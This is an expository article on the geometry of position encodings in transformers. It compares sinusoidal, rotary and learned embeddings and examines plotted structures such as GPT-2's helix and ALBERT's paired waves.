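# The geometry of learned, sinusoidal and rotary position encodings in transformers

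## How a transformer is told the order of its inputs

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and computes a representation of each item partly from the representations of the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models. Earlier recurrent networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so word order was part of the computation. A transformer processes all the words in parallel, which makes training fast, but its core operation, attention, does not depend on their order. Designers therefore have to supply the order separately, and any method of doing this is called *position encoding*.

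Many position encodings assign a vector to each position, and researchers have plotted these vectors. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they lie along a curve that resembles a helix. In image models, neighbouring patches have similar vectors. Interpreting these plots requires some knowledge of what attention computes and how the plots are made.

### Attention and its parts

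A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called the *token vector*, for each one. Image models can work the same way. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed these vectors to a standard transformer in place of token vectors.

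Attention multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For a pair of tokens, the *attention logit* is the inner product of one token's query with the other token's key, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates so that logits do not grow with that number. The *softmax* turns the logits for a token's query into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

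A *head* is one such set of matrices with its own pattern of weights. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in every layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in, and the running sum through the layers is called the *residual stream*. This view of the network comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Layer normalisation* shifts and rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a standard average and spread. The original transformer normalised after each addition, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues normalised before each block. When normalisation comes before the block, anything a model adds to its token vectors at the input is rescaled before it reaches a query or a key.

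### Three tokens in two orders

Suppose a model with no position encoding reads "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and in one head the query of "bites" has a logit of 2 with "dog", 0 with "bites" and 1 with "man". The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. In both sentences, the head's output for "bites" is 0.67 times the value of "dog", plus 0.09 times the value of "bites", plus 0.24 times the value of "man".

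Reversing the sentence does not change the three token vectors, so the queries, keys, values and logits also stay the same. The weighted sum for "bites" has the same three terms in a different order, so its output is identical. "Dog" and "man" also get the same output vectors as before, but in different positions, so the head cannot represent who bit whom.

Reordering the inputs to attention reorders its outputs in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(*PX*) = *P* Attn(*X*), where the rows of *X* are the token vectors and *P* is a matrix that reorders rows. Adding layers does not change this, because the other parts of a layer treat each token separately, so reordered inputs to one layer become reordered inputs to the next. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*,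 proves this by induction.

Position encodings have a large effect in practice. For *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a model to fill in blanks in text, with attention running in both directions. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, was 4.06 with a learned table of position vectors and 147.18 with no position encoding.

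Cirrincione states his theorem too broadly, for any transformer without a positional signal. His proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, but models that generate text have a *causal mask*, which sets the logit between a token and any later token to minus infinity, so the later token gets zero weight. With this mask, "bites" in "dog bites man" can draw only on "dog" and itself, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In "man bites dog", it draws on "man" and itself, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The outputs now differ, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation equivariant.

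A single masked layer still loses much of the order information. The last token attends to everything before it, so "man" gets the same first-layer output in "dog bites man" as in "bites dog man". The second layer can give "man" different outputs because its input vectors for "dog" and "bites" differ between the two sequences.

### Ways of supplying position

The most direct way to tell a transformer the order of its inputs is a *learned position embedding*, a table with one vector per position. The model adds the vector for position 1 to the first token's vector, the vector for position 2 to the second's, and so on, and training adjusts the table along with the rest of the model. "Dog" in first place therefore enters attention as a different vector from "dog" in third place. BERT, GPT-3 and the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues all use learned position embeddings. As Li points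 out, the design does not force neighbouring positions to have similar vectors, so any order in the table comes from training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that such a model has no vector for any position absent from training, which fixes the longest input it can take.

Vaswani and colleagues preferred a *sinusoidal encoding*. It also adds a vector to each token vector, but a fixed formula sets that vector's coordinates to sines and cosines of the position at many different frequencies. Since the formula gives a vector for any position, they thought it might let a model work on sequences longer than those in its training data. When they tried a learned table instead, the translation results were nearly identical.

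*Rotary embedding*, or RoPE, introduced by Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) in *RoFormer*, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, just before the model takes their inner product. It adds nothing to the token vectors. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their inner product unchanged, so position affects the logit only through the *offset*, the distance in positions between query and key. A given query and key therefore get the same logit at positions 7 and 5 as at positions 107 and 105. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at its own rate, from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian in the standard setting (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*). According to Li, most open language models since 2022 use RoPE,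 including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The makers of some closed models, such as GPT-4, have not published what they use.

A model can also omit position encodings and rely on the causal mask alone, an approach called *NoPE* (no position encoding). Haviv and colleagues found that this made little difference to a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, which had a perplexity of 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with a learned table. They conjecture that such a model can in effect count how many tokens precede each token. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes instead that the mask makes the vectors of nearby tokens similar, and that this similarity carries the position information. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has no explicit encoding in its attention, but it is a poor test of the mask alone because, according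 to Li, it also contains recurrent components that are sensitive to order.

A few models instead add a number to each attention logit based on the offset between the two tokens. T5 learns these numbers, and ALiBi applies a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance. Neither has position vectors to plot, but both are useful for comparison on long inputs.

### Tools for looking at position vectors

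The *inner product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. *Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, giving a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions.

The *Gram matrix* of a set of position vectors contains the inner products between all pairs of vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their inner products with themselves minus twice their inner product with each other, so the matrix determines every distance. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix therefore have the same shape and differ at most by a rotation or a reflection. Replacing the inner products with cosines gives a matrix that is convenient to display as an image, and Zuo and colleagues use such images to show similarity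 fading away from the diagonal. A *similarity map* is an image of the cosines between one position's vector and all the others.

A Gram matrix is *translation-invariant* if each entry depends only on the offset between the two positions, so that positions 3 and 5 have the same inner product as positions 103 and 105. Every diagonal of such a matrix is constant, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix.

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, is the usual way to plot vectors with hundreds of coordinates in two dimensions. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The share of the total variance that a direction accounts for is its *variance explained*. A plot of the first two directions loses little if they together explain 95 per cent of the variance, but omits most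 of the variation if they explain only 30 per cent.

The same coordinates can be computed from the Gram matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. We first subtract the average from the vectors and compute their Gram matrix. We then scale each eigenvector of that matrix to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The entries of the resulting vector are the positions of all the points along one principal direction. Cirrincione works in reverse, starting from the distances he wants between positions and constructing vectors whose distances match them as closely as possible.

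The order of position vectors matters, but PCA ignores it. The values of one coordinate at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on form a sequence, which a Fourier transform breaks into waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more whole cycles over its length. The strengths of those waves are the *frequency spectrum*. A coordinate that oscillates steadily has nearly all its strength at one frequency, while a jagged one has its strength spread over many.

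### Four points on a circle

For example, positions 0 to 3 could have the vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The first two coordinates move a quarter turn round a circle at each step, and the third stays at 1. A vector's inner product is 1 + 1 = 2 with itself, 0 + 1 = 1 with a neighbour on the circle, and −1 + 1 = 0 with the point opposite.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
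| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row repeats the one above it, shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The matrix is translation-invariant, and it also closes on itself, because position 3 is a neighbour of position 0. The eigenvectors of any matrix with this wrap-around pattern are waves, which makes them easy to guess and check:

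- The flat wave (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as (4, 4, 4, 4), so its eigenvalue is 4.
- (1, 0, −1, 0), which makes one cycle in four steps, comes out as (2, 0, −2, 0), an eigenvalue of 2.
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which makes two cycles, comes out as all zeros, an eigenvalue of 0.
- (0, 1, 0, −1), the one-cycle wave delayed by a step, also has the eigenvalue 2.

These numbers, 4, 2, 0 and 2, are also the Fourier transform of the first row.

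The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues describe the circle. Scaling them to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of 2 gives (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Pairing their entries position by position recovers the original points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvalue 4 comes from the constant height of 1, which PCA removes by subtracting the average vector. The two directions of the circle then explain half the variance each. Because their eigenvalues are equal, PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes within the plane, so a plot may show the circle rotated by any angle.

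This calculation depends little on the particular numbers. Any first row of the form (*a*, *b*, *c*, *b*) gives the same eigenvectors, and the two equal eigenvalues become *a* − *c*. If *a* − *c* is positive, plotting along their eigenvectors gives a circle whatever process produced the similarities, so a circular plot is weak evidence about that process.

The Gram matrix also differs from what a head computes. If a model adds a position vector *p* to a token vector *e*, the logit between positions *i* and *j*, before scaling, is (*e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) *M* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ)ᵀ, where *M* combines the head's query and key matrices. This expands to four terms, of which only *p*ᵢ*Mp*ⱼᵀ depends on the two positions alone. That term equals the Gram matrix entry if *M* leaves vectors unchanged, but *M* is learned and differs from head to head. The shape visible in a plot therefore may not show what attention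 does, because a head could give no weight to the plane in which the position vectors form a circle, or depend heavily on a direction that barely appears in the plot.

A reader may also want to know whether any property of an encoding's plotted shape predicts how accurate a model will be beyond its *trained length*, the length of the longest input in its training data. Staying accurate on longer inputs is called *length generalisation*. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested for it by training models on problems of up to 20 items and then giving them problems of up to 40. Cirrincione, who measures how closely an encoding's geometry matches the statistics of a body of text, warns that a better match does not guarantee better accuracy on a task, even when length is not an issue.

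## The sinusoidal encoding as a curve of known shape

The shape of the sinusoidal encoding follows from its formula, without any training, so it is a useful reference for reading plots of learned vectors. Vaswani and colleagues gave each position vector *d* coordinates, 512 in their base model, and filled them in pairs. For position *t* and pair number *m*, which runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, the two coordinates are

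sin(ωₘ*t*) and cos(ωₘ*t*), where ωₘ = 1 / 10000^(2*m*/*d*).

The number ωₘ is the pair's frequency, in radians per position. It is 1 for the first pair and shrinks by a constant factor from each pair to the next, down to about 1/10,000. The fastest pair therefore completes a full turn in about 6 positions and the slowest in about 60,000.

With *d* = 4, the encoding has two pairs of coordinates, with frequencies 1 and 0.01. Position 0 has the vector (0, 1, 0, 1), position 1 has (0.84, 0.54, 0.01, 1.00) and position 2 has (0.91, −0.42, 0.02, 1.00). The first two coordinates change a lot at each step and the last two hardly change.

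### Lengths, shifts and inner products

The squares of a sine and a cosine of the same angle sum to 1, so each pair is a point on a circle of radius 1. The squared length of the whole vector is therefore *d*/2 at every position. With 512 coordinates, every position vector has length 16.

Moving from position *t* to position *t* + *k* adds *k*ωₘ to the angle of pair *m*, whatever *t* is. For each *k*, one fixed matrix therefore maps every position vector to the one *k* places later. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper on how language models reason, gives this matrix explicitly, with a two-by-two rotation for each pair along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vaswani and colleagues had noted that the later vector is a linear function of the earlier one, and they chose the formula because they thought this would make it easy for a model to attend by relative position. Because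 the matrix is a rotation, it also preserves lengths and angles, so the stretch of the curve from position 0 to 50 has exactly the same shape as the stretch from 1,000 to 1,050.

For positions *t* and *s*, the sine-cosine pair with frequency ω contributes sin(ω*t*)sin(ω*s*) + cos(ω*t*)cos(ω*s*) = cos(ω(*t* − *s*)) to the inner product of the two encodings. The full inner product is the sum of these cosines over all pairs. It depends only on the offset *t* − *s*, so the Gram matrix is translation-invariant.

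Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *TENER*, a paper on finding names in text, prove this and point out a drawback. Since cos(−*x*) = cos(*x*), a token three places earlier has the same inner product as one three places later. A head can still tell the two apart if its matrix *M* applies a rotation. Rotating the key's position vector forward by one step before taking the inner product gives the sum of cos(ω(*t* − *s* − 1)), which is largest when *s* = *t* − 1, the previous token. But the model has to learn such a matrix. When Yan and colleagues put two random matrices between the vectors, they saw no clear relation between the result and the offset.

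### Lines, circles, helices and tori

A corkscrew has the shape of an ordinary helix, which combines motion round a circle with steady motion along an axis. A *generalised helix* can have any number of circles, and the steady motion, or drift, is optional:

*x*(*t*) = *c* + *t* *v* + Σ *r*ₘ (*a*ₘ cos(ωₘ*t*) + *b*ₘ sin(ωₘ*t*)).

Here *c* is a fixed centre, *v* is the drift per position, and *r*ₘ is the radius of circle *m*. The vectors *a*ₘ and *b*ₘ have length 1 and span the plane of that circle. These planes are at right angles to one another and to the drift.

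The term comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which applies it to the vectors that three language models form for the numbers 0 to 99. Their definition is looser because it allows ellipses as well as circles and planes that are not perpendicular, but it always includes a drift. With enough circles, the formula fits any finite sequence of points, so the description is informative only when the circles are few compared with the points. Kantamneni and Tegmark used at most four, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a check, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order and found that this fit had no causal role in the model's additions.

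The main cases differ in how distance depends on the offset *k*. The last column of the table is for a centre *c* at the origin.

| Shape | Circles | Drift | Squared distance at offset *k* | Do inner products depend only on the offset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | none | yes | *v*²*k*² | no |
| Circle | one | no | 4*r*² sin²(ω*k*/2) | yes |
| Three-dimensional helix | one | yes | *v*²*k*² + 4*r*² sin²(ω*k*/2) | no |
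| Winding on a torus | two or more | no | sum of 4*r*ₘ² sin²(ωₘ*k*/2) | yes |

A torus is the surface of a doughnut, and two angles specify a point on it. A curve that advances both angles at constant rates winds round the torus in both directions at once. With more than two circles, the torus has more dimensions, but the curve still advances each angle at a constant rate.

Distances depend only on the offset in all four cases, and essentially no other curves have this property. John von Neumann and Isaac Schoenberg studied such curves in 1941 under the name *screw lines*. *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) explains that a screw line in *d* dimensions has only finitely many frequencies, roughly *d*/2. The distances also determine the curve's shape, because a lemma in *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* (2010) shows that two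 screw lines with the same distance at every offset are congruent.

Requiring the inner products to depend only on the offset is stricter. It rules out drift, because the vectors on a drifting curve grow longer as the curve moves away from the origin. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) states the corresponding result for position encodings, that any exactly translation-invariant encoding with finitely many coordinates consists of periodic waves side by side. The circle of four points in the previous section is a small example.

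The sinusoidal encoding winds around a torus made of *d*/2 circles of equal radius, with no drift. Its fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian per position, and a positive whole number of radians is never a whole number of turns, so that pair never returns exactly to an earlier point and the curve never closes.

A three-dimensional plot can make the curve look like a helix. Suppose we plot sin *t*, cos *t* and sin(0.01*t*) from the four-coordinate version, leaving out cos(0.01*t*). For the first hundred positions the third coordinate rises almost steadily, and the plot shows a helix with about sixteen turns. The curve then peaks near position 157 and comes back down through the same region. Positions 0 and 314 nearly coincide in the plot, although their full vectors are almost at right angles, because the missing coordinate is 1 at position 0 and about −1 at position 314.

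The apparent drift is still usable provided the inputs are short, because the slowest sines are almost proportional to position over a few hundred positions. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, fitted a linear regression to sinusoidal vectors for 512 positions and recovered the positions with an average error of 0.0.

### Why two frequencies are not enough

Dividing the sum of cosines by the number of pairs gives the cosine similarity. With frequencies 1 and 0.01, the similarity at offset 1 is (cos 1 + cos 0.01)/2 = (0.540 + 1.000)/2, or about 0.77. At offset 3 it is (−0.990 + 1.000)/2, about 0.005. At offset 6 the fast pair has nearly completed a turn, and the similarity is (0.960 + 0.998)/2, about 0.98. A position's encoding is therefore more similar to the one six places away than to the next one.

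The confusion can extend to much larger offsets. At offset 628, the slow pair has made almost exactly one turn and the fast pair almost exactly a hundred, so the similarity rises back to 0.97. The table shows how this changes with more pairs.

| Offset | 2 pairs (*d* = 4) | 4 pairs (*d* = 8) | 8 pairs (*d* = 16) | 256 pairs (*d* = 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
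| 6 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 628 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 | about 0.2 |

Four pairs hardly help at offset 628. Their frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each is ten times the next, so the three fastest pairs all return close to their starting angles at this offset, after about 100, 10 and 1 turns. Eight pairs include frequencies in between, such as 0.316. The pair with that frequency has made 31.6 turns at offset 628, so it points in a very different direction from where it started. With eight pairs, the next token is more similar than the token six places away, but the token six places away is still more similar than the one three places away. With 256 pairs, similarity decreases with distance across all four offsets.

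The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares the pairs to the digits of a binary number. The last digit changes at every step and separates neighbours, while the leading digits change rarely and separate distant numbers. The comparison is loose, since sines vary smoothly and binary digits jump, but it explains why an encoding needs both fast and slow pairs.

The spacing of the frequencies also determines how similarity falls with distance. At a given offset, the slow pairs have barely turned and each contributes nearly 1 to the average, while the fast pairs have turned many times and their positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Because the frequencies shrink by a constant factor from one pair to the next over a range of 10,000, multiplying the offset by ten moves about another quarter of the pairs from the slow group to the fast one. For 512 coordinates,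 the similarity is about 0.68 at offset 10 and 0.44 at offset 100. However, plots by Yan and colleagues show that the inner product sometimes rises slightly as the distance grows.

### Is the sinusoidal pattern really missing?

Every diagonal of the sinusoidal encoding's Gram matrix is constant by construction, so the matrix is translation-invariant. Learned position embeddings often have a Gram matrix that is nearly translation-invariant. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) contrast the two and write that the sinusoidal encoding's weak off-diagonal inner products suggest "an absence of such patterns", which is wrong as a statement about the Gram matrix.

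The 2024 sentence also conflicts with the definition in Wennberg and Henter's own earlier paper, *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021). There they call inner products translation-invariant if they form a Toeplitz matrix. They measure how close a matrix is to this form by the share of the variance among its entries that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explains, and the sinusoidal encoding would score 1, the maximum. A table in the 2021 paper nevertheless lists the encoding as not translation-invariant. That entry is defensible if it refers to attention logits, since a head's matrix *M* can destroy the invariance, but the 2024 sentence is about the inner products themselves. The source it cites does not support it either, since Wang and Chen report "obvious periodic patterns" in the sinusoidal similarities.

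Similarity does differ in how quickly it falls, and where. The sinusoidal similarity drops by about a third over the first ten positions and then changes slowly for hundreds more. A heat map therefore shows a narrow bright diagonal against gently changing shades, which a viewer could mistake for no pattern.

However, the off-diagonal values are not always weaker than those of a learned table. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a language model with 89 million parameters and a table of 256 positions on short stories. He measured how well a coordinate's value at one position predicts its value up to 20 positions later. This correlation faded more slowly for the sinusoidal encoding than for his learned table. He also points out that, for vectors of equal length, a slow fall in similarity is equivalent to a curve that moves in small steps. With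 512 coordinates, neighbouring sinusoidal vectors are about 13 degrees apart.

The encodings also differ in how they distribute their variance. Wennberg and Henter ran PCA on a sinusoidal encoding with 128 coordinates and found that the top three components hold 28 per cent of the variance, the top five 37 per cent and the top ten 52 per cent. It takes ten components to reach half the variance, compared with between four and ten for the BERT and ALBERT tables in the same study. A three-dimensional PCA plot of the sinusoidal encoding omits almost three quarters of its variance.

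Even 28 per cent is surprisingly high for 64 circles of equal size. Over a very long run of positions, all 128 components would have nearly equal shares of the variance, and any three would hold about 2 per cent. But BERT and ALBERT have tables of 512 positions, and over that range 33 of the 64 sinusoidal pairs do not complete a single turn. Many of the arcs they trace rise and fall almost in step, so PCA combines them into a few leading components. The 28 per cent figure therefore depends on the number of positions analysed as well as on the encoding.

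### The "double helix" of 2023

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023), an early attempt to plot these curves inside a working transformer, shows the same effect. Lu and Guo trained a small model to translate Portuguese into English, with 128 coordinates per vector and four layers each in its encoder and decoder. They first ran PCA on the raw sinusoidal vectors for 80 positions. The plot showed an arch, which they compared to the Gateway Arch in St. Louis, and the variance was spread across many components. An arch is reasonable to expect because 46 of the 64 sine-cosine pairs don't complete a turn over 80 positions.

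Lu and Guo then ran 1,000 random sentences through the encoder and averaged the output vectors at each position, hoping to cancel out word meanings and leave only position. The averages followed a helix, and three components dominated the variance. The decoder's final output again formed an arch, but its second attention layer produced another helix. The paper's title refers to these two separate helices, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, not to intertwined strands as in DNA.

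They also argued that position vectors with shift-invariant inner products must lie on a torus, with the helix and the straight line as limiting cases. The torus claim agrees with the mathematics above. The limiting cases need more care, because a helix with real drift does not have shift-invariant inner products. A short arc of a very large circle can approximate drift while keeping the invariance, and the two would look the same in a plot covering the length of one sentence.

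Lu and Guo concluded that the model compresses position into three dimensions and leaves the other 125 for meaning. Their plots are suggestive, but they come from one small model, and Lu and Guo did not test whether removing those three dimensions would disrupt its use of word order. Averaging also does not fully isolate position, because some words are more common at the start of a sentence than in the middle, and the average at each position keeps some trace of the words that usually occur there.

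## The curve in the learned position embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

Unlike the sinusoidal curve, any curve in a table of learned position embeddings comes from training. Because the table is part of the model's weights, researchers can plot it without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 small, the table has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers.

### The helix in GPT-2

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on GPT-2's learned position embeddings and found that the top three principal components explain about 90 per cent of the variance, compared with 28 per cent for the sinusoidal encoding. In a three-dimensional plot, the vectors follow a helix from the first positions to the last.

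Others had already noticed parts of the pattern. Yedidia credits Lukas Finnevden with noticing that the cosine similarity between rows rises and falls periodically, and a Reddit user with noticing that single coordinates trace rough sine waves. Both observations follow from a helix. Its circular part makes the inner product oscillate with the offset, and each of the 768 coordinates is mostly a weighted sum of the three helix coordinates, two of which are a sine and a cosine. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) also credits Adam Scherlis, who wrote about GPT-2's embedding weights in 2022.

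Yedidia repeated the plot for nine versions of GPT-2, four released by OpenAI in different sizes and five trained by Stanford on OpenWebText, a public dataset. All show a clear helix except gpt2-xl, OpenAI's largest, whose curve is only faintly helical. The Stanford helices are shakier than OpenAI's, with more loops, and have less of their variance in three dimensions. Yedidia could not explain these differences, but they show that the GPT-2 design alone does not determine the number of loops.

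In OpenAI's models, the helices are frayed at the early positions. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions and ran PCA on the remaining 924, the fraying disappeared and the top three components explained a substantially larger share of the variance. A separate PCA of the first 100 positions showed them spaced well apart, but its axes are different, so the plot is not an enlargement of one end of the helix. The early positions seem to vary along directions in which the other positions hardly vary. In the Stanford models, dropping the first 100 positions made very little difference.

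The two end positions don't fit the curve either. Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because its vector is always an outlier, and position 1023, the last, turned out to be one too. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller network, reports a helix with special vectors at the same two positions. The last vector sits almost exactly at the centre of the plot. One guess, made in the post, is that this vector matters less because no later token attends to it. Another guess is that it received no training at all. In a common set-up the last token of the window has no next token to predict, so its position vector never affects the training loss and training doesn't move it onto the curve.

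### Lengths and angles

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large. After the first 100 positions or so, the length varies only moderately. The small attention-only network also has long vectors at the start and a fairly steady length afterwards.

The vector lengths help determine whether "helix" is the right word, since real drift would make the vectors longer towards at least one end, unless the coils narrowed to compensate. Fairly constant lengths suggest that some of the apparent drift in GPT-2's plot is part of a slow turn, as it was in the sinusoidal example with one coordinate missing. Gibson's "moderate variation" is still consistent with some real drift.

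The position vectors are also nearly at right angles to the token vectors. Gibson found a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15, an angle of about 81 degrees, for a "glitch token", a rare text fragment that the model handles strangely. Random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, but with some 50 million pairs of a token and a position, the largest cosine would be about 0.2 by chance. The token vectors therefore seem to overlap with the position directions slightly less than random vectors would. A scatter plot in the comments under Yedidia's post also shows that the token vectors have little spread along the three directions of the helix. So although the model adds the two kinds of vector together, a later layer can read position from one set of directions and the token from the rest.

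Gibson argues that it is useful for position vectors to be both at right angles to token vectors and steady in length, because layer normalisation rescales the sum of the token and position vectors. Suppose a token vector has length 3 and a position vector at right angles to it has length 1. Their sum has length √10, or 3.16, and after rescaling to length 1 the token's part has length 0.95. If the position vector had length 2, the token's part would have length 0.83. If the length of the position vectors stays constant, the same token enters attention at the same strength wherever it appears in the text.

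### BERT's table is less regular

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanks and can attend in both directions. RoBERTa is a retrained version of it, and both have tables of 512 positions. In their 2020 survey, Wang and Chen tested whether linear regression could recover positions from these tables and from the first 512 rows of GPT-2's, as it can from sinusoidal vectors. On positions left out of the fitting, the average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. They also fitted a classifier to tell which of two positions comes first. It was wrong 1.56 per cent of the time for GPT-2, 5.08 per cent for the sinusoidal encoding, 7.23 per cent for RoBERTa and 19.72 per cent for BERT.

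A large error in linear regression shows that BERT's table is not close to a line, but it doesn't establish Wang and Chen's conclusion that the table captures little about absolute position. Linear regression needs a direction along which the vectors advance steadily, and a curve can give each position a distinct vector without having one. If 512 positions were evenly spaced around a circle, no two would share a vector, but the best linear prediction would still be off by about 68 positions on average.

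BERT's training schedule accounts for some of the irregularity. BERT trained on 128-token texts first and 512-token texts later, and Wang and Chen's image of the cosine similarities has a visible break at position 128. An earlier blog post, *What has the positional "embedding" learned?* (2020), ran a similar regression and found that it did worst on BERT beyond position 400. The post attributes this to BERT's training, which did not always fill the 512-token window, whereas RoBERTa's did.

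Wang and Chen suspected that the training task matters too. A model that fills in blanks has access to words on both sides of the gap, so nearby words may be enough, while GPT-2 has only the preceding text. To learn why RoBERTa's table is more regular than BERT's, they trained a simplified RoBERTa with the small batches of the original BERT. Its similarity image resembled BERT's but lacked the break at 128, and they inferred that large batches make a table clearer. That inference is shaky because they also shortened the training texts.

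The choice of table had a modest effect on text classification. Wang and Chen initialized one-layer classifiers with each table and averaged their accuracy over six datasets. The average was 79.7 per cent with GPT-2's table, 78.7 with BERT's and 78.0 with random vectors. The gap between GPT-2's table and the other two learned tables was larger on long sentences.

### Pairs of waves in ALBERT

ALBERT is a compact variant of BERT whose position vectors have only 128 coordinates. Wennberg and Henter ran PCA on the position vectors of eight ALBERT and four BERT models, and on the models' token vectors for comparison. The table shows the results for four of these twelve models.

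| Model | Position vectors, top 3 | Position vectors, top 10 | Token vectors, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| albert-base-v2 | 44% | 100% | 21% |
| albert-xxlarge-v2 | 29% | 72% | 18% |
| bert-base-uncased | 25% | 62% | 12% |
| bert-large-uncased | 23% | 53% | 10% |

Across all twelve, the top ten components hold between 68 and about 100 per cent of the variance in ALBERT's position vectors and between 53 and 65 per cent in BERT's. Half the variance requires at most ten components for position vectors, but 27 to 39 for ALBERT's token vectors and 164 to 238 for BERT's. This gap is to be expected, since positions, unlike the tokens in a vocabulary, come in a sequence.

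The leading components of ALBERT's position embeddings are smooth waves when plotted against position. They come in pairs of similar frequency, like a sine and a cosine, and plotting the two members of a pair against each other gives a circle. In albert-base-v2, the first pair makes almost one full turn over the 512 positions, and other pairs make several.

A Fourier transform of the components of albert-base-v2 has peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns, among others, which correspond to wavelengths of about 512, 102, 34 and 10 positions. Neighbouring positions are less than one degree apart on the slowest circle and 34 degrees apart on the fastest, so the table combines slow and fast turns much as the sinusoidal encoding does. The transform measures only whole numbers of cycles, so a peak at 5 could come from a wave that makes 4.8 turns. If every wave made a whole number of turns, the last positions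 would meet the first ones and the curve would close.

Ten components hold nearly all the variance of albert-base-v2's position embeddings, and they come in pairs, so the curve is close to one that winds around a torus made of about five circles. A sinusoidal encoding with the same 128 coordinates has 64 circles. Wennberg and Henter also rebuilt the Gram matrix of albert-base-v2's position embeddings from its top 1, 2, 6 and 10 components. Constant diagonals appeared after only a few components, so the embeddings are nearly translation-invariant mostly because of these large circles.

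Wennberg and Henter also point out that ten components is close to nine, the number of binary digits needed to label 512 positions, and suggest that each component may act somewhat like a digit. The match is probably a coincidence, because ten components in pairs make only five frequencies, and because BERT's tables cover the same 512 positions but have a third or more of their variance outside the top ten components.

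Their plot of albert-base-v2 has outliers at positions 0 and 511, and GPT-2's table also has them at both ends. They explain the outlier at position 0 well. Every ALBERT input begins with the same marker token, so the model only ever receives the sum of that token's vector and the vector for position 0. Adding something to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so both vectors are largely arbitrary. They apply the same argument to position 511, which always holds a separator token. The argument is weaker there because separators also occur in the middle of inputs, where changing their vector would have an effect.

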